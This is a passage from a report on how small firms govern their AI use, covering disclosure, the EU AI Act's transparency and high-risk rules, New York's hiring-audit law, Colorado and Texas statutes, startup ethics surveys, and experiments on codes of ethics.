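Most small firms also depend on others for information about the AI they use. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Etheridge and Morais) reports that over half of the nearly 700 UK firms the British Chambers of Commerce surveyed in early 2026 used AI. Most relied on widely available tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and only about one firm in ten had a system tailored to its operations.

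A firm that builds on another company's model can disclose only what that company tells it and what it can find out by testing. Suppose the CV-ranking firm buys its language model from a large developer, and a customer asks whether the software treats older applicants fairly, whether anyone keeps the CVs, and who pays if a ranking is discriminatory.

The firm can investigate the first question itself by scoring CVs with altered dates, although it would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model. It can't test whether the supplier stores the CVs or trains on them, so it has to rely on the supplier's terms. Liability depends on contracts that an eight-person firm is unlikely to have negotiated. If the terms are unclear, the firm can honestly tell its customer only that it doesn't know. That is still useful, because the customer can then decide to remove names before uploading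 anything.

The Federation of Small Businesses (FSB), a British membership and lobbying organisation, also wants AI companies to explain data use and liability. In June 2026, alongside its report *The Confidence Code*, it called on the government to make "model cards", which are short standardised descriptions of AI systems, compulsory. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the format so that developers could state what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. The federation's version has a more commercial purpose. According to Business News Wales, which covered the federation's renewed call in July, the cards should let businesses understand how providers use their data and who is responsible when things go wrong.

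The federation surveyed 904 small business owners in November 2025. *FSB Calls For AI “Model Cards” For Small Firms* (Clark, 2026) reports that 55% of small businesses were using AI, up from 20% in 2023. The share worried about its risks rose from 73% to 92% over the same period, according to Caterer Licensee's *Trust Gap Threatens £42bn AI Opportunity, FSB says*. Inaccurate answers were the most common concern (54%), while 38% mentioned a lack of transparency about how companies train their models and 30% mentioned legal liability.

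These figures are good evidence that owners want more information, but they don't show that model cards would provide it in a usable form. The £42 billion in the headline doesn't measure the effect of the cards either. National Technology News' *FSB says AI fears preventing small businesses from adding £42bn* explains that the federation took the average 3% rise in revenue after firms adopted AI, then assumed that half of non-users would start and that existing users would use AI 50% more. It applied these figures to British SMEs' annual turnover of £2.8 trillion to get £42 billion. The calculation leaves out the possibility that some of the extra revenue would come from competitors.

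The CV firm could learn from a model card whether the supplier trains on customers' data, since the answer is the same for every customer. It could not learn how well the model ranks lorry drivers, because the supplier has probably never tested that. The firm would still have to run its own tests and write a description for employers, who would in turn have to tell applicants something.

### Whether small firms do more than they publish

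A small firm that publishes nothing about its AI may be neglecting the subject or handling it carefully without telling anyone. Research on corporate social responsibility, which covers issues such as working conditions and environmental damage, gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously.

A 2013 qualitative study by Baumann-Pauly and colleagues, *Organizing Corporate Social Responsibility in Small and Large Firms*, compared Swiss multinationals with Swiss SMEs. It concluded that the smaller firms were not necessarily less advanced in social responsibility. Their characteristics made it easier to build responsible practices into everyday work but harder to report on them to outsiders, while the reverse was true of large firms.

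The proposed explanation is that large firms find it easier to publish a report than to change their practices, while small firms find the reverse. A multinational's existing communications department can produce a report, but changing what people do in dozens of countries is slow and expensive. An owner with fifteen staff can change a practice by talking to them, whereas writing a report might take a week. If this explanation is right, counting published policies will make small firms look worse than they are.

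No study appears to have compared what small and large firms publish about their AI systems with what an independent observer finds them doing. The closest evidence is the claim by entrepreneurs in Winecoff and Watkins's study that their methods were sounder than their marketing.

The pattern may not carry over. The Swiss study covered firms in only one country, and a qualitative comparison can suggest an explanation but can't show how common the pattern is. The cost argument also depends on a small firm being able to see easily what needs changing. An owner walking through a workshop will notice a missing safety guard, but bias in a CV ranking is much harder to spot, so good practice in AI may be expensive for small firms as well as hard to publicise.

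### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act imposes four transparency duties, with no exemption for small firms. Some apply to the deployer and the others to the provider, the Act's term for a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name.

| Situation | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| People deal directly with an AI system | Provider | Make sure they know it is AI, unless this is obvious |
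| A system generates audio, images, video or text | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect that AI made it |
| A system infers emotions or sorts people into categories from biometric data | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it |
| A firm uses AI to make a deepfake, or publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI made it |

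The transparency duties have exceptions. For example, the marking duty doesn't cover tools that only help with standard editing, and a firm doesn't have to label a public-interest text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply whatever a system's risk class (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December to start marking their output. Since then, all four duties have applied to old and new systems alike. The European Commission left firms only 13 days to read its final guidance before the duties began. *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) came out on 20 July, although a draft had been available since May.

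Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For SMEs the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000.

Many small firms have little to do in practice. When the support worker at the booking-software firm has a chatbot draft a reply, then checks it and sends it herself, the customer is dealing with a person and Article 50 doesn't require a notice. If the firm sells dental practices a chatbot that answers patients directly, it has to make sure patients know they are talking to a chatbot. One line at the start of the chat would normally be enough, and the startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied already had one before it checked.

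Marking the text that the same chatbot generates is harder, because another company's model writes it. A twelve-person firm would struggle to add a detectable mark itself and will probably need its supplier to build one in. The firm would then be responsible for a feature that it can't inspect very well.

Article 50 also does little for the applicants at the CV firm. They never interact with the software, and its rankings are neither deepfakes nor published articles. The Act separately requires firms to tell people when high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, help make decisions about them, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me* reports that the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027. Where Article 50 does apply, it mostly requires firms to disclose that AI is present, so a patient would learn that they are talking to a chatbot but not how often it gives the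 wrong opening hours.

### Hiring tools in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to choose candidates to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

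The audits report an "impact ratio", which is each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

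In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information reached job seekers. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

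The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit, depending on how much weight their recruiters gave the scores. Employers make this judgement themselves, and outsiders can't see how they reach it.

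Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. Some are innocent, since the employer may not use such a tool or may have emailed its notice to candidates, but others are not, such as having an audit done and keeping the results private. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

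Employers may also be publishing mainly the favorable results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, people who worked in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market would have ratios below that threshold, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a motive to withhold a low ratio because it could help someone sue them for discrimination. One employer in the Cornell study published its audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

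The sample consisted mainly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates and leading providers of internships, so it provides little evidence about small firms. The researchers found no audits from employment agencies, which the law also covers. A thirty-person recruitment agency would have particular trouble producing a meaningful audit. If it screened 20 men and 20 women for a job and advanced ten men and eight women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's would be 0.8, but advancing one fewer woman would lower it to 0.7.

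The city lets employers that use the same software pool their data, which makes the numbers more stable. But applicants then learn how the tool performs across many employers, rather than at the agency judging them. Some employers in the study had posted the same report as their supplier, although the rules require each to publish its own. Neither employers nor their auditors usually have direct access to a supplier's model or training data.

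Later searches found more audits but no sign that publication had become routine. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered roughly 2% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest US companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Missing data could also distort the published ratios. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, if 20 more women had applied without stating their sex and the tool had rejected them all, the published ratio would still be 0.8, but the true ratio would be 0.67.

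### Official audits of the New York law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the department had received few complaints, was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources to make up for this (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The low number of complaints does not necessarily mean there are few violations, because applicants who never receive a notice are unlikely to know there is a tool to complain about.

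In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

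The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. All 32 came from lists of companies that had published audits, so the review could not have included an employer that had published nothing. This gives small firms a reason not to publish.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and check published audits more closely. But it declined to investigate why complaints were rare, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gave the department no power to look for such violations, whereas the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it had this power but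 rarely used it.

The department has since become more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget and more staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. A small agency may need to ask its suppliers before it can complete that list.

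## Customers, partners, investors and law as outside checks

Partners, customers, investors and insurers, like New York's regulator, can make a small firm explain its AI. Suppose the eight-person firm that ranks CVs wants to grow. A job board offers it 50,000 old applications to train on, provided the firm removes names and never uses the data to guess at anyone's health. The logistics company's purchasing department sends forty questions, including when the firm last tested its scores for sex and age bias. An investor asks whether any applicant has threatened to sue. The firm's insurer will cover discrimination claims only if the firm repeats the bias test every year.

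Each of these outsiders can do part of an oversight body's work.

| Outside party | What it can do | Part of a board's work | When it usually looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data partner | Set conditions on the data, or withdraw it | Interpreting principles, stopping projects | When signing the contract |
| Large customer | Ask questions, refuse to buy | Making the firm keep records and answer for them | Before buying or renewing |
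| Investor | Withhold money | Stopping or redirecting projects | Before a funding round |
| Insurer | Require a test, raise the price, exclude a risk | Setting minimum checks | At renewal, or after a claim |
| Regulator | Demand records, order changes, fine | Interpreting the law, stopping projects | Often after a complaint |

The job board has turned a broad aim, respecting applicants' privacy, into two prohibitions that staff can follow without debate. The questionnaire creates a record, because someone at the firm has to look up the date of the last bias test or admit that there wasn't one. (An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might answer many of the forty questions at once, which is part of its commercial appeal.)

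Outsiders are least useful as a channel for dissent. A programmer who thinks the founder is wrong about career gaps can't easily take the argument to an investor. The questionnaire may help, since "our biggest customer will ask about this" is probably more persuasive in a small firm than "I don't think this is fair". But the forty questions may not mention career gaps, because the purchasing department is thinking about the characteristics that discrimination law protects.

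*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) describes why outsiders might care about ethics at an AI startup. A biased product could harm the established technology company that supplies the startup, customers may work in industries with their own norms of social responsibility, and investors want to find the best startups. These reasons are all self-interested, so they do not guarantee that anyone will ask about the people the software ranks.

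### A survey of AI startups

The most detailed evidence on outside ties comes from *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), a survey of founders, technology chiefs and other executives at startups that develop AI products, conducted between January and March 2021. The researchers contacted 3,790 firms worldwide, most of them identified through Crunchbase, a commercial database of startups. Only 225 replied (6%). The main analysis covers 160 firms, which had 36 employees on average, though about a third had fewer than 11.

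Of the 160 startups, 93 (58%) had a set of ethical AI principles. Bessen and colleagues call these "codified", but they asked only whether a firm had a set of principles, so a firm with one page of broad aims and no procedures could answer yes. About 75% of startups with more than 50 employees had principles, compared with about 60% of smaller ones.

The survey then asked whether those principles had ever led the firm to do something costly.

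| Costly action taken because of the principles | Firms | Share of the 93 firms with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 37 | 40% |
| Stopped using certain training data | 33 | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 11% |

The paper's percentages are lower (23%, 21% and 7%) because they include firms without principles. More than half of the firms with principles had taken at least one of these steps. The others had not yet given up a sale, a dataset or a colleague because of their principles. Some of them may have ignored their principles, but others may never have faced a case in which the principles mattered.

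The survey can't show how large the sacrifices were. A startup that turned away a €500 job and one that gave up half its income would both count as having turned down business. The answers also came from executives describing their own firms, and Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that firms might have taken some of the actions without the principles.

### Data partners and experience of privacy law

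Bessen and colleagues looked at whether two kinds of outside contact were associated with having principles and taking costly actions. The first was working with another technology firm to get data, which 45% of the startups did. The second was experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The 63% of startups counted as having this experience had created a job to handle the GDPR, moved resources to deal with it, or deleted data because of it.

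The table gives the percentage-point differences between startups with and without each kind of contact, adjusted for size, location and who replied to the survey.

| | Shares data with a technology firm | Has GDPR experience |
|---|---|---|
| Has AI principles | +23 | +24 |
| Turned down business | +23 | +8 (could be chance) |
| Stopped using certain training data | +15 | +18 |
| Dismissed an employee | +10 | +5 (could be chance) |
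| Considered diversity when choosing training data | +19 | +12 (could be chance) |
| Offered training on unconscious bias | +5 (could be chance) | +14 (weak evidence) |

Startups with a data partner were more likely to report all three costly actions, while GDPR experience clearly predicted only dropping data. With 160 firms, the estimates are imprecise. The 23-point difference in adoption is compatible with a true difference of about 7 to 39 points, and the 24-point difference with one of about 8 to 40.

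Part of the difference in costly actions reflects the difference in adoption, because the comparison includes startups without principles. If partnered startups had acted on their principles only as often as other startups with principles, their 23-point lead in adoption would still have put them about nine points ahead on turning down business. Their actual lead on turning down business was 23 points, so they also seem to have acted on their principles more often.

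The result for GDPR experience and dropped data is harder to interpret because the same event could count toward both measures. A startup that deleted training data to comply with the GDPR counts as having GDPR experience, and it may also have attributed the deletion to its principles when reporting it.

It is also unclear who the data partners were. Bessen and colleagues describe them as high-technology firms and emphasise large cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but the survey question referred only to "other technology firms". In the later survey that Impink presented, 48% of startups shared data with a technology firm, but only 15% shared data with one of those three. Many partners in the earlier survey may therefore have been smaller companies with less power to impose conditions.

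### Why the survey doesn't show cause

A data partner could lead a startup to adopt principles by making them a condition of access, or by advising it through a training programme for startups. But a cautious partner might also choose startups that already have principles, in which case the principles came first. Either explanation would produce the same 23-point difference. Bessen and colleagues collected all the answers at one time, so they can't establish which came first, and they say they cannot rule out the second explanation.

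A startup's product could also lead to both its outside ties and its adoption of ethical principles. A startup that analyses patients' scans needs data from other companies, has to deal with privacy law, and has obvious reasons to think about ethics. Perhaps none of this is true of one that predicts rainfall for farmers. The two startups would then differ because of their products, even if no outsider had ever asked about principles.

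To make the comparison fairer, Bessen and colleagues weighted the startups so that those with and without principles were similar in age, size and location. They also used a standard correction for differences between firms that replied and firms that didn't. Neither method can adjust for unmeasured differences, such as how much a founder cares about ethics. Founders who care more may be more willing to answer a survey that asks about ethics, so 58% could be too high for startups in general.

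The two kinds of contact also explain little of why some startups had principles and others didn't, since each statistical model accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Whether a founder had a data partner is therefore a poor guide to whether the startup had principles.

Customers are a plausible influence too, but the survey provides less evidence about them. More than 40% of the startups with principles sold to healthcare or financial services, and Bessen and colleagues think startups probably follow the norms of their customers' industries. The figure alone doesn't establish this, since many startups without principles may sell to the same industries. The published ethics questions don't cover customers' questionnaires or insurance, so the survey has no direct evidence on either.

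### What investors seem to reward

The evidence on investors is contradictory. The working paper's abstract reports that startups with later-stage funding from institutional investors were more likely to have principles, but its results show that they were 25 percentage points *less* likely to have them. In a further analysis, startups with both this funding and money raised before 2020 were more likely to have principles than startups with only the older money, but still about 17 points less likely than startups with neither. Only about one in nine firms had later-stage funding, so none of these figures is very reliable. The abstract of the published version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), no longer lists funding among the predictors.

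Impink's later survey had 376 responses from 4,593 startups (8%) and may include some of the same firms. The share with principles was almost the same, at 59%. Startups that shared data with technology firms were again more likely to have principles. Having principles was not related to raising more money, but startups that had dropped data, turned down business or hired programmers from minority groups were more likely to receive further venture funding.

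Impink calls a policy a weak signal, and costly actions, such as giving up a customer, may be a stronger one. But these actions may not be what attracts funding. A startup with plenty of customers can afford to lose one, and investors would like it for having so many.

Impink's summary gives the direction of these relationships but not their size, so a founder can't use it to estimate how much an ethical refusal might be worth. It also doesn't show that investors asked about ethics before funding anyone.

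### The EU AI Act's terms for small firms

A firm can't replace a regulator as it can a customer, partner or investor. The EU AI Act has no general exemption for small firms, and a firm's duties depend mainly on what its system is for. An eight-person company whose system ranks job applicants therefore has heavier duties than a large company whose staff use a chatbot to edit emails.

The EU changed many of the AI Act's dates and some of its duties in 2026. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring had been due to apply six days later. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards and late appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

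| Duty | Applies from | Treatment of small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned uses of AI | February 2025, with bans on AI-made sexual images of people without their consent and child sexual abuse material added on 2 December 2026 | Same bans for everyone |
| Support staff's understanding of AI | February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 | Same duty, with official help aimed at smaller firms |
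| Tell people about AI under Article 50 | August 2026 | Same duties, with a lower limit on fines |
| Meet the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Simpler paperwork |
| Meet the high-risk rules for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Simpler paperwork |

The Act requires firms to support their staff's understanding of AI, which it calls AI literacy. This duty applies to deployers as well as developers, so it covers the twelve-person booking-software firm even if the firm only uses other companies' chatbots. Originally, firms had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, considering what staff already know and whom the AI affects, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An hour spent going through the approved tools and their common mistakes would be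 a sensible start.

Smaller firms may describe their high-risk systems on a simplified form, which official assessors must accept. The ten-person startup studied by Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos was still waiting for this form. Small and medium-sized enterprises may also simplify some parts of the required quality management system, the written procedures for keeping a high-risk product within the law. Previously only micro businesses could do this. Firms that belong to a larger group or have certain ownership ties to other companies are excluded.

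The amendments extend several of these terms to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the medium-sized category. The Commission's proposed definition, as given in a Council of the EU document, covers companies with fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These companies get the simplified form and the lower limit on fines, but not the simpler quality management system.

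Under the Act, quality management should be proportionate to a firm's size, but every developer must still be rigorous enough to comply, and the standard for the product stays the same. At the CV firm, one person could write a short testing procedure where a large company would need a department, but the test would still have to work. National authorities must consider a small firm's economic viability when they set penalties, which may reduce a fine but doesn't remove the duty to comply.

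Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In Raposo's view, the EU mainly gained time. This is a fair description of the high-risk rules for small firms, because the underlying requirements remain and much of the simplification depends on a form and guidelines that the Commission has to produce. The extra 16 months for hiring tools still help a firm that has nobody to read the law, but they also leave rejected applicants without the protection for that long.

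### Old products, suppliers and bias tests

Three details of the amended Act matter particularly to a firm like the one that ranks CVs.

If the firm has its product on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if it later makes a significant change to the design. It could keep selling the same version to new customers without meeting those rules. (Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, whether or not their design changes.) The exemption spares small firms from rebuilding old products, but it could discourage improvements. For example, taking career gaps out of the scoring would make the software fairer, but if that counted as a significant change, the firm would have to take on the full set of duties.

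The Act also gives small developers some help in dealing with their suppliers. A company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's developer on the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply. The amendments added fines for breaking this duty. The CV firm has almost no bargaining power with the much larger company that sells it a language model, but it could cite this duty when asking how the model behaves. Some free and open-source components are exempt, though not general-purpose AI models.

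Suppliers can more easily avoid a related duty. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must share documentation and known faults, unless it has clearly specified that the system may not be used this way, which it can do in its terms.

Finally, the amendments let more firms use sensitive personal data to test for bias. The CV firm might suspect that its treatment of career gaps harms people who have been ill, but can't test this properly without knowing who was ill. The 2024 Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases. Deployers and developers of other systems may now do so too, if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as invented records, would not work. They must restrict access, record their reasons and delete the data afterwards, so even a firm that otherwise relies on principles needs some codified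 practice before it can run such a test lawfully.

### Colorado's lost exemption

American states have treated small firms less consistently. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the law would also have required risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments, and firms would have needed the assessments to qualify for protection against enforcement. The law included an exemption for small deployers.

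None of this took effect. The state delayed the law from February to June 2026, and its attorney general said he would not enforce it over the summer while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay them.

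The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and concentrates on notices, documentation and consumers' rights. But the law firm Alston & Bird points out that the law has no exemption for small deployers. A ten-person employer in Colorado that would have been exempt from most of the old law therefore has to comply with the new one.

The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, defines the technology broadly, including rankings and scores that only assist a decision about someone. Under the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the duties apply when the technology materially influences a decision in areas such as employment, lending, insurance, healthcare and the sale or rental of homes. The CV firm would probably have duties as a developer if it sold its software to a Colorado employer. It is less clear whether the law would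 cover the booking firm's prediction of missed appointments. A note that helps a receptionist decide whom to remind might not affect access to healthcare, but a score used to decide who must pay a deposit could.

### Texas and the use of recognised frameworks

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, rewards firms for using a recognised framework. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state, whatever their size. It bans a short list of practices, including developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.

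A firm can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's guidance on generative AI, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. The NIST guidance is a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. ISO/IEC 42001 might qualify as another such framework, though the law does not name it.

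A small firm can get the same protection more easily. The law also protects a firm that discovers a violation through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or from a report by a developer, a deployer or anyone else. If the CV firm's programmer spends an afternoon comparing scores for altered CVs and finds a violation, the firm could rely on that test without adopting a framework. The law therefore gives firms less reason to codify their practice than it first appears to, but the firm would still need a record to prove how it found the problem.

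The state's attorney general is the main enforcer, and individuals can't sue under the law. After a complaint, the attorney general can ask a firm to describe its system's purpose, data, known limitations, performance measures and monitoring after release. A firm that has kept no records would have to reconstruct this information. Once a firm receives notice of a violation, it has 60 days to correct it, send supporting documents and make any necessary changes to its internal policies.

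If it doesn't, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each correctable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each uncorrectable one. The amounts don't depend on the firm's size. For a company with annual sales of $1 million, the lowest penalty for an uncorrectable violation would be 8% of sales, whereas the EU limits fines for breaking Article 50 to 3% for a company that small.

However, the discrimination rule would do little for applicants with career gaps. It requires intent, and under the law a worse result for one group does not by itself prove intent. Nobody at the CV firm meant to disadvantage parents or people who had been ill.

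A small firm that sells in several places can't treat any of these laws as settled. Lowenstein Sandler also mentions a Trump administration executive order challenging state AI laws, which makes it harder to predict which duties will last. If the firm keeps a basic file on each system (what it is for, what data it uses, how staff tested it and what went wrong), much of it should remain useful whichever laws stay in force.

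### Harms that cost outsiders nothing

The main objection to relying on outsiders is that they look for problems that could hurt themselves. The job board worries about a leak of its data, the investor about a lawsuit and the insurer about a claim. They may miss harm that doesn't affect them, such as an applicant losing a job because of a three-year career gap.

Outsiders can also make matters worse. The logistics company's purchasing department may ask for fairness while its hiring manager asks for the old scoring back. A board inside the CV firm could at least consider the applicants' interests separately from the customer's, although being on the firm's payroll might influence its members.

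This objection is strongest where the law doesn't make outsiders responsible for harm to others. An employer that could be liable for sex discrimination has a selfish reason to ask whether a ranking tool disadvantages women. The Act's rule on written agreements gives a model supplier a reason to help an eight-person customer it might otherwise ignore. Law can therefore widen what outsiders care about, but only for harms that lawmakers have recognised and that someone is likely to discover. New York's experience suggests that rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain, and Texas also relies on complaints.

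Many firms have few outside ties. In the survey by Bessen and colleagues, 55% of startups had no data partner and 37% had no GDPR experience. The two were almost unrelated, so roughly one startup in five probably had neither. These startups were developers, and most were listed in a database of funded companies. A small deployer, such as a letting agent who uses a chatbot to summarise tenants' applications, is less likely to have an investor or a data partner, and tenants don't send it questionnaires about its use of AI.

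Such a firm still has to obey the law, but a legal duty is a weak check if nobody checks whether the firm meets it. Dentists and solicitors at least answer to a professional regulator, but the letting agent may not have one.

One demanding customer can sometimes protect people outside its own business. If the logistics company insists that the CV firm test its software for sex bias, and the firm then corrects the model that all its customers share, applicants to a small bakery benefit too, even though the bakery never asked for the test. They don't benefit if the firm adjusts only the scores in the logistics company's account.

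## Direct evidence on whether codified AI governance changes outcomes

Customers, insurers and lawmakers ask firms for AI policies, tests and records partly because they expect these to prevent harm, but few researchers have tested whether these practices do so. Most studies of responsible AI in companies describe how people work and the obstacles they face, but don't measure whether anyone outside the company is better off.

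Wesley Deng and colleagues' *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviews 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Some of the studies used more than one method.

| Method | Studies using it | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry (watching and questioning people as they work) | 3 | Not given |
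| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not given |

Only about one in eighty of the 161 studies was a controlled experiment. Researchers can learn from interviews why a programmer skipped a bias test, but to find out whether applicants would have fared better if the programmer had run it, they need a comparison, ideally between similar teams randomly assigned different instructions. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues consider it unclear whether the findings carry over to generative AI.

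### From improvised to formal practice

The review does find a clear change in how companies work. In the earlier studies, staff tested for unfairness mainly after a public incident or because one person pushed for it, and some developers came across bias "by happenstance". Since 2023, researchers have more often found regular testing procedures, internal audits and compulsory checklists. Some employees' performance targets now include documentation.

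Part of this change may come from differences in whom researchers interviewed. One of the recent studies interviewed specialists in AI fairness, who are more likely than ordinary programmers to have a testing procedure. A researcher avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought AI ethics had become a more important issue, but a change in attitudes does not show that results changed.

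Organisations can also carry out a formal step badly, and a process measure would still count it as done. In fields such as finance, recruitment and healthcare, organisations required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone who knew how to do it. In one study, participants tried to reduce sex bias by deleting the column that recorded sex, although other data can reveal much the same information. In another, people ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the results to justify the model.

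Several studies report that people who work on responsible AI fear it is becoming a "check-the-box" exercise, which Deng and colleagues attribute to shortages of time, money and staff. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development.

Startups have more trouble than large technology companies getting organisational support for responsible AI work, because they are trying to survive and have to release products quickly. This finding is based on six studies, including the Manchester research on toolkits by Crockett and colleagues. It doesn't show that startups' products do more harm, because it is about support for the work rather than the results. Deng and colleagues consider it an open question who should be responsible for this work in a startup.

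They also warn regulators about "symbolic compliance", a form of decoupling in which a firm satisfies the law only on paper. Their main precedent is American employment law, where firms responded to discrimination law by setting up personnel procedures. Courts came to accept these procedures as evidence of care even where the firms' practices hadn't changed.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

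A controlled experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect, although it concerns software rather than AI. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

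Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then worked through 11 dilemmas about topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. For each, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

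The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. The result did not change when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the company's page.

Two of the dilemmas resembled well-known scandals. One was about software that cheats a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did, and the other about taking an employer's data home.

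| Share choosing the more dubious action | With the ACM code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the test-cheating software: students | 17% | 21% |
| Write the test-cheating software: professionals | 43% | 38% |
| Copy work data to a personal drive: students | 0% | 3% |
| Copy work data to a personal drive: professionals | 10% | 11% |

The experiment had so few people in each group that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. On the test-cheating software, the professionals' answers are compatible with the code lowering the share who would cheat by about 13 percentage points or raising it by about 24. The result is good evidence against a very large effect but much weaker evidence against a smaller but useful one.

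Participants in the comparison group had just read that their employer cared about ethics, so McNamara and colleagues tested whether a code adds anything to that general message, not how a code compares with no message about ethics.

The ACM code is also closer to written principles than to codified practice, so the result may not apply to a specific rule such as "use only these two chatbots". Participants in the experiment faced no deadline, impatient customer or penalty. The null result is therefore most relevant to a founder who plans only to circulate a page of principles.

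The experiment partially replicated an earlier one by Cleek and Leonard, who tested business students and also found no significant effect. But McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, so the wider evidence is mixed.

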